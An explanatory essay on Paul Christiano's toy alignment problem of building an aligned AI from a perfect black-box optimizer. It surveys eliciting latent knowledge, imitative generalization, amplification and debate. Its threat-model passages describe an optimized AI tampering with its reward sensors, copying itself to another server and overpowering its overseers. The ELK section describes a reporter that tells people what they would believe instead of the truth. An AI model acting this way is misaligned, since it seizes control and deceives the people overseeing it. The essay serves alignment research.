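# Paul Christiano's "Aligning a toy model of optimization": building an aligned AI from a black-box optimizer

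## The box, the unaligned AI it gives, and what would count as success

Paul Christiano's *Aligning a toy model of optimization* (2019) is a short post that poses a problem in AI alignment. Alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that do what the people relying on them want, even when the systems are more capable than those people. Most current AI comes from machine learning, in which a computer searches a huge space of possible programs for one that scores well on some measure. Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, replaced that search with an imaginary box that always finds the best-scoring answer. He asked whether anyone could use the box to build an aligned AI, or whether wide access to it would "result in doom".

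He calls the box Opt. It takes a program U, which reads a string of n zeros and ones and returns a number, the string's score. Opt then returns the string with the highest score:

Opt(U) = argmaxₓ U(x)

The whole operation costs n times as much as running U once. For n = 100 there are 2¹⁰⁰ strings, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and brute force has to run U on every one of them. Opt does the job for the price of 100 runs. To put illustrative times on this, if one run takes a microsecond, Opt finishes in a ten-thousandth of a second and brute force needs roughly 40 million billion years. (For a U that uses randomness, Christiano skips the full definition and suggests imagining that Opt returns a random string within one standard deviation of the best expected score.)

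Christiano calls the likeness between Opt and machine learning vague. Real training improves a program in many small steps and can get stuck, whereas Opt's search always succeeds. This makes the toy problem easier to reason about than the real one.

### What one call to Opt can do

Suppose each bit of x stands for one of the n true-or-false variables in a logical formula, such as "(a or not b) and (b or c)", and U returns 1 if those values make the formula true and 0 otherwise. Calling Opt once and then running U once on the string it returns shows whether any assignment makes the formula true.

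That problem, satisfiability, is the standard member of a class called NP. A yes-or-no question is in NP if, whenever the answer is yes, there is some short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means in a number of steps no greater than some fixed power of the input's length. P is the class of questions that a computer can answer quickly with no evidence supplied. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can quickly check a proposed group by looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every set of 300. Problems like this one and tens of thousands of others can be translated into satisfiability and back, so a fast method for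 any of them would give a fast method for all.

Mathematical proof better illustrates Opt's power. Let x encode a formal proof, and let U be a proof checker that returns 1 if x proves the theorem. One call to Opt finds a proof if one fits in n bits. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of seven famous problems, including whether P equals NP. Complexity theorists joked that a proof of P = NP would earn all seven million, as Fortnow recounts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026).

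So Opt can answer any NP question. An NP oracle, a box that instantly answers any NP question with a yes or a no, can also do what Opt does, at least for a U that runs quickly. Suppose an engineer has only this oracle and wants the best string for a U that writes its scores in b bits. She first asks whether any string scores in the upper half of the possible range. Each answer halves the range, so b questions are enough to find the top score. She then asks whether any string beginning with 0 reaches that score. If one does, she sets the first bit to 0, and otherwise she sets it to 1. She finds each later bit the same way, keeping the earlier bits fixed.

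Suppose n = 3, scores run from 0 to 7, and the only best string is 101, with a score of 6. The engineer first finds the top score by asking whether any string scores at least 4 (yes), at least 6 (yes), and at least 7 (no). The engineer then finds the string by asking whether any string scoring 6 starts with 0 (no), whether one starts with 10 (yes), and whether it is 100 (no), so it is 101. This takes six questions, only slightly fewer than the eight runs of U needed to score every string. With n = 100 and 32-bit scores, the engineer needs only 132 questions, while scoring every string would take 2^100 runs.

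Buck, a commenter on Christiano's post, called Opt "an NP oracle". He also spelled out that U has to be an ordinary program, with no calls to Opt.

### Whether anyone could build the box

Suppose U returns 0 on every string except perhaps one, and a searcher can only feed strings to U and read the scores. Each 0 rules out only the string she tried, so she cannot know whether a better string exists until she has tried practically all 2ⁿ. This part of the answer is certain because it follows from counting alone.

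A searcher who can read U's code can sometimes find the best string without running anything. If the code adds up the bits, for example, she can see that the all-ones string wins. P versus NP is the question of whether some method of reading code always gives a fast answer, and it is open as of December 2026. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that no such method exists. Fortnow does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine", but Scott Aaronson, another leading complexity theorist, now feels that one "is not far" (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, Axios).

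Aaronson changed his mind the same week that AI systems proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. That theorem concerns computations built only from additions and multiplications. These may be much weaker than ordinary programs, so Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) still describes P versus NP as far out of reach.

Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not show that a code-reader needs 2ⁿ runs. It would rule out methods whose running time grows like a fixed power of the input size, but many running times lie between those and brute force. In October 2026 an OpenAI model found a method in between. For satisfiability with clauses of a fixed length, its running time has an exponent that grows slightly more slowly than n, which refutes a widely used conjecture called the exponential time hypothesis. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that this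 does not carry over to NP in general because rewriting other problems as formulas of the right kind adds too many variables. Most choices of U would have the same problem, since the rewriting adds variables to track U's steps. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the algorithm's settings that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, so it does not help at any size a person could use, including n = 100.

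Wei Dai, a computer scientist, asked Christiano in the comments whether an AI could match one built with Opt only by using Opt as a black box, since searching without it takes 2ⁿ runs in the worst case. Christiano agreed that this was the only way. The builder of an aligned AI must therefore use the same tool as the builder of an unaligned one, and can influence the result only by choosing U and deciding what to do with the string Opt returns.

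### The unaligned benchmark

The strings that Opt searches can encode anything, including programs, so an optimizer can be used to build an AI. Christiano's recipe calls Opt twice. He leaves out the details, and the version below is one natural way to fill them in.

The builders first collect data from many sensors. One input is a reward channel, carrying a number that the operators raise when they like how things are going. The data must also include the system's own past actions, so that their effects show up in it.

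The first call finds a model of the world, M. Each string x encodes a program that predicts the next sensor readings from everything before them, and U scores the program by how much probability it assigned to the actual readings. M is the program with the highest score.

In the second call, x encodes a policy, a rule that picks an action based on everything observed so far. U runs the policy inside M. The policy picks an action, M predicts the resulting readings and reward, and this repeats for as many rounds as the builders care about. U then adds up the predicted reward. The call returns π, the policy with the highest total, and the builders connect it to the real world. If M and π are each a million bits long (an invented figure), each call takes as much compute as a million runs of its scoring program. The number of runs needed for brute force would have 301,030 digits.

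Christiano admits that this "isn't a great design". He intends it as a benchmark, a simple and powerful AI that any aligned design has to match.

This AI is likely to be dangerous because the second call ranks policies only by the number on the reward channel. Christiano had worked through the consequences in March 2018 for a more realistic benchmark, which combined a planner in the style of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, with a learned model of future observations and human ratings of the predicted results. He argued that such a system is ultimately trying to make its sensors show good things. It can do this by making the world good or by controlling what reaches the sensors. The second will generally be easier, because the signal in a wire is subject to far fewer constraints than the state of the world.

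Christiano thought that once the system's plans become complicated, trying to catch the tampering by watching what the system does is hopeless. Even an AI of merely human ability could get an outside attacker to corrupt a sensor, or set up a copy of itself on another server to arrange the tampering. The search also favors attacks that nobody notices, because it selects for whatever earns the most reward and such attacks earn a lot.

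Guarding the reward channel more closely stops weak policies from tampering with it, so they will look well behaved, but a strong enough policy can still get at the channel by overpowering the people who guard it. Money, computing power and allies all help a policy do this and keep control of the channel afterwards. This is why Christiano specifies a long time horizon and a reward channel that is hard to influence when he warns that the Opt-built AI "may competently acquire influence". Rohin Shah, who summarized the post in the comments, also named seizing the reward channel as the most obvious way for it to go wrong.

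The argument is sharper for Opt than for AlphaZero in one way, because π is the best policy inside M and won't overlook an opportunity there as a half-trained system might. If tampering scores highest inside M, π tampers. But π is the best policy only inside M, and Opt picked M for predicting past data, which may contain no successful tampering. M could be wrong about the results of tampering or about something else, and the second call to Opt would then pick whichever policy gained most from the error. This failure is different from a competent power grab but no more reassuring. Christiano's intended benchmark is the case where M is good enough for a competent power grab.

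### What counts as success

Christiano aims for an AI that gains influence as effectively as the benchmark but uses it on people's behalf, to give them security and the resources "to reflect and grow wiser". The AI should also stay responsive to their instructions. It needs to be good at gaining influence because it will share the world with AIs like the benchmark, and they will get the resources if they are better at acquiring them.

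Christiano also wants the aligned AI to use hardly more resources than the benchmark. If the benchmark uses C and the aligned AI uses (1 + ε)C, then ε is the overhead. Ideally ε shrinks towards zero as the models grow more complex, and at worst it stays below some fixed number. Suppose alignment adds 10,000 bits to the program that Opt must find and doesn't change the resources U needs. The overhead is 10 percent on a program of 100,000 bits and 0.1 percent on one of ten million bits, so this design meets the ideal. Another design might make four full-sized calls where the benchmark makes two. It would use twice the resources at every size, a constant factor that Christiano would tolerate. If the number of calls kept rising with the size of the model, the design would fail both standards.

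Christiano remarked in 2017 that anyone can avoid building a dangerous AI by building a spreadsheet instead, so a safe approach also has to be judged by how much capability it gives up. The further aligned AI falls short of the benchmark, the more pressure everyone is under to risk using unaligned AI instead, and the most capable systems will come from whoever accepts the most risk. Governments could in principle agree to limit this race, but a country that handicapped its own AI industry would have to trust its rivals to do the same, and a bigger handicap would make agreement harder. Christiano also had a more practical reason for holding aligned AI to the benchmark. Researchers can usually tell whether a method is roughly competitive, but they are bad at judging how far short an uncompetitive one will fall, so a looser standard invites wishful thinking.

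Dai suggested dropping the requirement at first and looking for any aligned AI, even one that called Opt many more times than the benchmark. If nobody could manage that, the competitive version would look hopeless. Christiano asked what would then count as a solution, and whether imitating a human and running the imitation fast would do. Dai guessed not, since the imitation might have selfish goals. Christiano was willing to relax the requirement only to a polynomial slowdown, meaning a running time that is at most some fixed power of the benchmark's. He considered the toy setting useful mainly because it narrows the search for a solution or makes an impossibility argument easier to find, and it does much less of either without a limit on the slowdown.

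The strict standard might be impossible to meet, and researchers might never be able to show that it is. They could then spend years on it when a less ambitious method would have been safe enough in practice.

### The expensive version

Anyone can write one form of Opt today, a loop that runs U on all 2ⁿ strings and keeps the best. Using this loop in the recipe turns the benchmark into an AI that people could run, though Christiano notes that it would be terrible. At 40 bits, or five characters of text, the loop already has to run U about a trillion times.

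Christiano expects this slow benchmark to be easier to match because its optimizer is no longer a black box, a reason Dai guessed and Christiano confirmed. The builders of the aligned AI can use 2ⁿ runs and can see inside the loop. They could, for example, examine every candidate instead of only the winner, which would merely double the total compute if each examination takes as much as U does. They could also replace the one large search with about a thousand smaller ones, since searching over strings ten bits shorter takes 1/1,024 as much compute. Christiano still calls the problem non-trivial, and failure even here would leave him fairly pessimistic about machine learning.

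They don't mention one complication in their exchange. If an aligned program needs ten more bits than π, finding it takes ten more runs of U with the magic box, but 1,024 times as much compute with the loop. A design that relies on finding a slightly longer program could therefore succeed with Opt and fail badly against the slow benchmark, so solving the magic version would not automatically solve the buildable one.

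## A policy that reports everything the unaligned AI knows

Christiano hopes to solve the toy problem with another policy, π+, whose answers to questions reflect "everything π knows". The builders would ask π+ what it would be best to do in their situation, rather than connect π to the world.

People who follow this advice should gain influence about as effectively as π would, because π+ can use everything π knows about gaining influence. Christiano also hopes that π+ would know enough about human preferences to be corrigible, meaning that its users could correct it or change its instructions without it resisting. If π's plan works by feeding false pictures to a camera, people could ask π+ about that before carrying out the plan.

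Opt returns whatever scores highest, so the builders need an objective that gives good answers the highest score. They also need to argue that a suitable π+ exists and is only slightly more complicated than π, because Opt runs the scoring program once for each bit it searches for. Suppose M and π take 1,000,000 bits each, and π+ consists of π plus 10,000 bits, making it 1 percent longer. The builders can hold π fixed and have Opt search only for the added bits. That takes 10,000 runs, compared with two million for the benchmark's two calls, so the overhead is half a percent if every run takes the same compute. A run might well take more compute here, because the new scoring program has to judge answers.

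### What a policy can be said to know

Christiano calls "everything π knows" a slippery phrase. A policy need not contain any statement about the world. What he has in mind is roughly what an idealized Bayesian would believe after learning that π achieves a high reward. (A Bayesian holds a probability for every claim and revises it by the rules of probability as evidence comes in.)

Suppose an observer thinks rain has a 20 percent chance and then sees a policy take an umbrella. If she knows that the policy takes one exactly when rain is coming, she can be certain of rain. If the policy is half-trained and takes an umbrella on 90 percent of wet days and 30 percent of dry ones, she should raise her estimate only to 43 percent. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why Christiano finds the update more straightforward when π is actually optimized. Opt guarantees that no other policy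 of the same length scores higher in M, so any habit that hurts π's score must also have some benefit that makes up for it, while a policy trained in small steps may have habits with no such benefit.

Since π is best only inside M, its umbrella is evidence of real rain only to the extent that she trusts M. Christiano thinks writing the objective for π+ probably requires understanding this kind of update.

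### When one reasoner knows all that another knows

Christiano had tried to state the goal more precisely in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), about five months before he posed the toy problem. He wanted to define when a question-answering system A is better informed than another computation C, such as the search that produced π.

A's beliefs are its answers. For C, Christiano allows any reasonable way of ascribing beliefs, which roughly means any method that leaves the hard work to C. For example, someone could assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer from its moves how much it thinks a pawn is worth. A's answers have to be at least as good as the beliefs that any such method ascribes to C.

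It would be too much to ask that A be more accurate about everything. Even learning a true fact can push some estimates the wrong way, as when a correct report of clouds raises the forecast of rain for a day that stays dry. Christiano therefore defines "better informed" through the trust of an observer. Let 𝔼¹ and 𝔼² be two sets of beliefs, so that 𝔼¹[X] is the value 𝔼¹ expects for a quantity X, and let 𝔼 be the observer's own beliefs. Let F be the fact that the two sets of beliefs have some particular "nice" property. Then 𝔼¹ dominates 𝔼² if this equation holds for all such facts F and all quantities X that stay within fixed limits:

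𝔼[X | F] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | F]

In words, whatever the observer learns about the two sets of beliefs, her best estimate of X is her best estimate of what 𝔼¹ expects. If X is 1 when a camera has been tampered with and 0 otherwise, and she hears that 𝔼¹ puts it at 0.7 and 𝔼² at 0.2, she settles on 0.7. She would ignore the 0.2 completely only if she thought 𝔼¹ had already taken account of whatever lay behind it. ("Nice" properties are simple ones that, when true, she could confirm by checking finitely many estimates to limited precision. Without some such limit, an X that refers to 𝔼¹'s own estimates could produce a paradox.)

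For the toy problem, 𝔼¹ would be the answers of π+ and 𝔼² any beliefs that someone could reasonably ascribe to π. If π had a plan for tricking its users, the users would not expect the plan to get past π+, though it still might. Christiano's reason for accepting this weaker assurance is that people worry about AI because they expect something bad to happen, and dominance would remove that expectation.

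The definition also depends on who the observer is. From Christiano's viewpoint, a debate that he judges might dominate C, but one that Alice judges cannot unless he believes that she knows everything he knows. A commenter asked about a random number the observer has just thought up. No other system could know it, so none could satisfy the equation. Christiano agreed that 𝔼¹ has to know every fact the observer knows, and said he would like a definition without this requirement. He suspected that such a definition would need an account of justified belief, on which he thought philosophers had not made enough progress for his purposes. Until someone finds such a definition, the engineers who build π+ might have good reason to trust it while its users, who believe different things, do not.

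One of Christiano's candidates for A looks like a job for Opt:

A[C](Q) = Answer(Q, a\*), where a\* = argmaxₐ Info(a, Q)

Here Q is a question and a is a string of advice about as long as C's description. Info scores the advice, and Answer uses the best string, a\*, to answer Q. Both functions are computed by HCH, an idealized tree of humans who can each pass subquestions to further copies. If an ordinary program could replace HCH, one call to Opt would find a\*. But a\* depends on Q, so each new question would need another call, while the benchmark makes two calls in total.

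Christiano also doubted that the construction would work without limits on what the humans could read, since arbitrarily complex inputs are likely to make people behave badly. He would restrict them to inputs they can handle sensibly. This restriction is especially important with Opt, which will find the most misleading string if that string gets the highest score.

Christiano was most worried about computations that work for reasons nobody can follow. In one of his examples, a program predicts whether the stock market will rise by filling in a large table of numbers. Of all the tables that obey certain consistency rules, it picks the one with the largest determinant and reads its forecast from one corner. The other entries may encode beliefs about other events. A good track record is evidence that the corner entry is reliable, but it does not reveal what the other entries mean. To interpret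 them, a reasoner has to guess which row goes with which event. Christiano hoped that the right guess could be recognized because it would explain both why the rules hold and why the forecasts come true. He called this discussion "pretty speculative". π+ would face the same translation problem if π's reasoning were this foreign.

### Searching for knowledge that people can use

In 2020 Christiano proposed searching for the knowledge itself, written in a form people can reason with. He called the method "learning the prior", and it later became known as imitative generalization.

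The builders have a set of past questions x with known answers y, and new questions they want answered. Let Z be a body of background material, such as trends, models and numerical estimates. A human judges how plausible Z is before seeing the data, which gives Prior(Z). She also says what she would predict for a question x if she took Z as given, and a program f learns to imitate these predictions. The method then looks for the Z that maximizes

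log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y | x, Z)

with the sum running over all the past questions. The builders use the winner, Z\*, together with f to answer the new ones. If an ordinary machine-learning model fits the old data, its answers to new kinds of questions depend on quirks of how its makers trained it. Here they depend on what a person would conclude from Z\*.

The first term penalizes far-fetched assumptions, and the second rewards fitting the data. Suppose Z₁ has a prior of 2⁻¹⁰ and gives each correct answer a probability of 0.9, while Z₂ has a prior of only 2⁻⁴⁰ but gives each correct answer 0.95. In base-2 logs, after 100 data points the simpler Z₁ scores higher, at about −25 to Z₂'s −47. After 1,000 points, Z₂ scores higher, at about −114 to Z₁'s −162. Z₂ overtakes Z₁ at the 385th point, when its better predictions outweigh its lower prior.

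Given programs for Prior and f, a single call to Opt would find Z\*. This would remove a difficulty Christiano took seriously, since searching over long texts may be extremely hard. But Opt wouldn't supply the two programs, and using it makes f harder to get right. Christiano planned to improve f and Z together in small steps, so f had to be accurate only for texts close to the current Z. Opt searches all 2ⁿ texts at once. If f wrongly gives high probabilities to the right answers on even one strange text, Opt can return that text. The builders could correct f with fresh human judgments and call Opt again, but every round adds to the overhead.

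Another problem is that Z may have to be very long to match a powerful AI. Christiano gave the example of a text trillions of words long. At ten bits a word (an invented figure), a trillion words would take ten million times as many runs of the scoring program as a million-bit policy. He originally suggested replacing the text with a second model that could produce any word of it on request. In later comments he was less optimistic about such "massive compression", and had come to think that Z would have to reflect the structure of the unaligned network itself. That seemed to him really hard, and perhaps just the original problem in another form.

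### Reporting what a human would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why it is hard to write an objective for honest answers. They published the report through the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano had founded.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor forecasts what the camera will show if the AI carries out a given plan, and the AI picks a plan whose footage looks good to people. Some of these plans swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, so the builders add a reporter, which can look inside the predictor and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. This setup is close to the toy problem, with the predictor as M and the reporter as the addition that turns π into π+.

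The obvious objective is to reward correct answers in cases simple enough for people to know what happened. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would get full marks. The direct translator converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted footage would believe, and reports that. Their answers differ when the tampering is good enough to fool people, which is when the builders most need an honest report.

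Using Opt doesn't help, because the two reporters tie and Opt could return either. It might even make things worse if the labels contain errors. Suppose people label 10,000 cases and get three wrong. The human simulator copies the mistakes and matches all 10,000 labels, while the direct translator matches 9,997. Opt would then never return the translator, though training in small steps might still happen to find it. Christiano and colleagues thought that labeling errors could be managed, for instance by penalizing an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is better. They expected the tie to be harder to fix.

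One proposed way to stop the reporter from simulating a human observer is to train it on better data. The labels could come from the person operating the vault, who knows that she tampered with the camera through a particular software flaw. An observer might not think of that flaw, but a reporter could simulate an observer who checks every flaw a human could think of. AI assistants could teach the labelers more science, but then a reporter could simulate the better-informed labelers. A machine-learning search may also acquire some kinds of knowledge much more efficiently than scientists can, even with AI help. With resources close to the benchmark's, people might never catch up with the predictor.

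Learning the prior is meant to close that gap by finding the best Z that the same budget allows. But this Z may still predict the footage perfectly without containing anything that corresponds to a diamond, a problem Christiano and colleagues call ontology mismatch. People could take Z as given and still not know how to label the vault's contents. This problem applies even if the search for Z succeeds completely, so it applies to Opt as well.

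Christiano and colleagues also considered penalizing length, since a simulator has to contain a whole model of a human and a translator does not. But they saw no obvious limit to how long the translator may grow as the predictor's concepts move further from human ones, while the simulator's length stays the same however complex the predictor becomes. Suppose π takes 100 million bits, the translator 200,000 and the simulator 50,000. The translator makes π only 0.2 percent longer, so a suitable π+ exists with low overhead, but a length penalty would still lead Opt to return the simulator.

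They had more hope for a penalty on computing time. The translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, while the simulator has to interpret the footage from scratch. The penalty might therefore lead training to select the translator if the training questions forced the simulator to solve hard enough problems, but they didn't know how to construct such questions. Christiano put the chance that any method could solve the problem in the worst case at perhaps 50 percent.

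By then he was also asking for less than he had in 2019. Christiano and colleagues wanted honest answers only to plain factual questions, such as whether the diamond is in the room. They considered judging how good an action's consequences are "way outside the scope". Instead, a person would use factual answers to compare possible versions of herself a day later, preferring one who has eaten to one who missed a meal. The version she trusts most would choose the next version in the same way, and the last person in a long chain would judge the AI's action. The AI would have to predict the choices of everyone after the first person. Christiano and colleagues thought it could do this well enough, because an unaligned AI also has to plan for a long series of future copies of itself.

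### ARC's work in 2025 and 2026

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were most excited about examining why a reporter's answers are consistent with each other. The translator's answers are consistent because they expose structure already in the predictor, while the simulator's are consistent because it searches for a story that people will find consistent. An objective that distinguished between these reasons would let training favor the translator, but the researchers did not know how to define a "reason".

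The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since turned to a more general version of this problem. It describes its current work as theoretical research on formal mechanistic explanations of what neural networks do. *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in an outside review of the field, gives the immediate goal as predicting properties of a network's outputs by reasoning about the network, at least as accurately as by running it on a sample of inputs. According to ARC's list of recent posts, one of its researchers wrote that the group made its fastest conceptual and theoretical progress since 2022 in 2025. ARC has also launched a public contest to improve these estimates for simple networks with random weights. This work is still far from producing a reporter that can tell whether a diamond is in a vault.

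Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he describes a plan to explain a network's behavior during training, use the explanation to predict what the network will do in new situations, and build a better training objective from those predictions. ARC has recently spent little time using explanations to define objectives, because Christiano expects finding explanations to be the bottleneck.

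Christiano thinks good explanations very likely exist. The plan also needs them to be not much harder to find than the behavior they explain, which he thinks is less likely than not. His standard for π+ is similar, since reporting what π knows should be only slightly harder than finding π. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the plan fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

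## Running amplification or debate on the box

In ordinary machine learning, Christiano would expect to train π+ by iterated amplification. A person takes a question too hard for her, splits it into smaller ones, gives those to copies of the current model and combines the answers. A new model then learns to give the combined answer directly. A person helped by copies of the new model can tackle harder questions, and after many rounds the model should approximate HCH.

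Christiano points out that amplification does not optimize a single objective, so running this loop with Opt takes too much compute. Opt needs a finished U before it starts. In round k, U has to compare each candidate with a person helped by the model from round k − 1, which doesn't exist until the previous call returns. So k rounds take about k calls, while the benchmark makes two. With million-bit policies and twenty rounds (both invented figures), the loop would run the scoring program twenty million times, compared with two million for the benchmark.

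Letting each candidate be its own helper would take only one call to Opt, but it would reward consistent answers even if they were false. U would score x by how closely its answers match those of a person assisted by copies of x, and Opt would find the best match. Suppose there is a chain of a thousand yes-or-no questions. The person can answer the first one alone, but she needs each answer to work out the next, and an error in one reverses the next. A model that gets only question 500 wrong disagrees with her twice, on question 500 and on question 501, where she relies on its wrong answer. A model that gets question 1 wrong and reasons correctly from there disagrees with her only once, so Opt would choose it over the first model even though all thousand of its answers are wrong.

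Christiano mentioned one possible escape, which is to make the policies grow quickly. Copies of an n/2-bit policy oversee the n-bit policy, copies of an n/4-bit policy oversee the n/2-bit one, and so on down. The number of bits Opt has to search for is then

n + n/2 + n/4 + … < 2n

so the total cost is about twice that of the last call alone. For a million-bit policy there would be about twenty calls, but together they would search for fewer than two million bits. The copies also take time to run. If ten of them help to score each candidate, and running time is proportional to length, scoring takes six times as long as running the candidate alone. That is still a constant factor.

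This arithmetic doesn't show that the smaller policies can oversee the larger one. Ten copies of a 500,000-bit policy can do more computation than one copy, but they contain no more facts. If the million-bit policy relies on something that doesn't fit in 500,000 bits, the overseers have to get it by questioning the larger policy or reading its code, which raises the same translation problem that makes π+ hard to train. Christiano thought it more likely that a solution would avoid anything like amplification.

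### Why small steps help

Ordinary training, or local search, already produces a new model at every small step, and amplification can use that series. Dai asked whether this meant starting each new model from the parameters of the last one. Christiano replied that there is no need for separate models. The current model helps compute the reward, training uses that reward to make one small update, and the updated model helps compute the next reward.

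In the chain of questions, the model that is wrong about everything would first learn to answer question 1 correctly. The person would then disagree with its answer to question 2, and its other answers could be corrected in turn, up the chain. Opt has no intermediate steps in which this could happen.

Dai worried that an update that makes the model better at its current training task might make it worse at the subtasks used to compute rewards. Training on all the earlier tasks as well might not prevent this. Christiano proposed making judging part of the task, with roughly half the weight on what the builders care about and half on the subtasks that come up in evaluation. The model may sometimes get worse at one or the other, but training pushes up the weighted total.

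Christiano admitted two difficulties. The mix of subtasks keeps shifting as the model changes, so training has no fixed target. Learning both to do the work and to judge it must also not be much harder than learning only to do it, or the aligned AI falls behind the benchmark.

Christiano considered it reasonably likely that local search is easier to align than Opt, and proposed a simple model of local search as the next problem to study. But he was uneasy about relying on the difference, because one step of local search looks a lot like generating a batch of options and picking the best. A step that tries 1,024 small variations of a model and keeps the best one does what the brute-force version of Opt does with ten-bit strings. Christiano would find it surprising if people could align local search but not this kind of brute-force search. At best, he thought, the long sequence of steps might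 help.

### How far debate and amplification reach

Dai suspected a deeper mismatch, and Christiano agreed with him: Opt can answer NP questions, whereas amplification and debate correspond to something higher. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, explain the comparison with a game. Alice and Bob are two AI systems, and the judge is any program H that runs quickly. If Alice makes one statement x and the judge checks it, she can win exactly when some x passes the check, which is an NP question. Now let Bob reply with y. Alice wins only if she has a statement that survives every possible reply:

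there is an x such that for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1

where q is the question under debate. If Alice recommends a vacation in Alaska and the judge can compare any two destinations, Bob wins by naming a better one. Alice's only safe opening is the best destination there is.

Each further move adds another "there is" or "for every", and the resulting series of classes is the polynomial hierarchy. P is at the bottom, NP is at the first level and the two-move game is at the second. If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play answers every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially long.

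Irving and his coauthors give the example of counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. She has to divide her total between the two halves of the range, so she says there are four up to 8 (true) and three from 9 to 16 (false). Bob points to the false half, and she has to divide that one the same way. After four rounds she is defending the claim that 15 is prime, so the judge only has to check one number. When counting primes of up to 100 bits, a hundred rounds replace about 2¹⁰⁰ checks.

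Opt can't find perfect play in such a game directly. Given a fixed program for Bob, it can find the program for Alice that does best against it, and a second call can find the best program for Bob against that Alice. But finding a statement that no reply can defeat would mean calling Opt from inside U, which the rules forbid.

An aligned design may still be possible. The benchmark is also limited to Opt, so an aligned AI can match it without solving all of PSPACE. Building one is hard because the builders have to check the benchmark's knowledge with a tool no stronger than the one that produced it.

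Amplification reaches PSPACE too. Irving and colleagues note that PSPACE also describes recursion of modest depth, in which a question splits into subquestions, which split again, and so on. They expected the two methods to have similar power in theory. But debate can be shallower. It can find the best of 1,024 destinations in two moves, while an amplification tree that compares them in pairs needs ten levels.

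In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), Evan Hubinger classified several methods by the complexity classes they access. He assumes a human who can solve any problem in P and a training process that always reaches the optimum. A method "accesses" a class if the human has some strategy under which every optimal model correctly answers all the problems in that class. His results are lower bounds, so a method may access a larger class than the one he lists.

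Hubinger first placed both debate and "weak HCH" in PSPACE. Weak HCH is the version of amplification in which the humans exchange ordinary text. In his proof, the human simulates a computer one step at a time and passes the computer's whole memory along in each question, so the memory has to be small enough to write out. He later corrected the class for weak HCH to EXP, which contains the problems solvable in exponentially many steps. In the new proof, each question asks about one memory cell at one time, for example "what is in cell j after step i?" The human answers by asking about step i − 1. Even when i is exponentially large, its digits fit in a short question.

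The correction is compatible with the 2018 result because Irving and his coauthors considered only modest depth, and these chains of questions can be exponentially deep. The correction offers little help with Opt, because if each round of amplification extends correct answers by one link, a chain of 2¹⁰⁰ links needs 2¹⁰⁰ rounds.

A commenter objected that no physical machine can solve problems outside P, so safety arguments about optimal models don't apply to any model people could build. Another replied that knowing what happens at the optimum is still useful, much as a proof that a learning algorithm converges given unlimited resources is a reason to trust it more. Irving and his coauthors had called their complexity arguments "analogies only".

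### What honest play costs

In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half of the range contains the lie, and he may have to count the primes to find out. The 2018 argument assumes he has unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) point out that under this assumption an honest debater might need brute-force search to win. They designed debates in which the honest side needs time of order T log T to defend a computation of T steps, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays constant as T grows. This requires the debaters to write out the whole argument in steps that a human could check.

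The judge can need to do very little work. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues have Alice write down the output of every logic gate in a circuit, and Bob points to one that is wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice and checks that gate against its two inputs, which takes about 23 bits of reading for a circuit of a million gates. But the debaters are again assumed to have unlimited computing power, so the result bounds only the judge's work.

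Debates that examine one part of an argument without writing out the rest are vulnerable to the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest Alice splits an easy question into subclaims so hard that Bob can't find the false one, even though he knows there is one. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Bob instead assigns a probability to each subclaim, and Alice has to pick one that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither of them can locate the flaw, Bob wins. This works when Bob has computing power comparable to Alice's, but it also lets him defeat some correct arguments. Alice can reliably defend a true answer only if she finds a stable argument for it, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities.

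The main theorem originally contained an error in the definition of stability. Three researchers who found and fixed it then worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol, which Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) describe in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers are sound and support it, and Alice says 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 must be bad, so Bob has a better than one-in-four chance of catching her by checking one at random. If Alice says only 50 do, a single bad paper could overturn the result, and his chance may be as low as one in 50. The protocol lets Bob reject arguments this sensitive.

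Li and his coauthors measure sensitivity by a number ρ, roughly 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. If Alice lies and the argument has d levels, Bob catches her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, so the builders need to repeat the debate on the order of ρᵈ times. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, that is about a thousand debates, while checking every branch would take 99⁵ (9.5 billion) judgments. They prove that a protocol that can only ask for human judgments, and can't look inside the process that produces them, can't do substantially better on the same argument.

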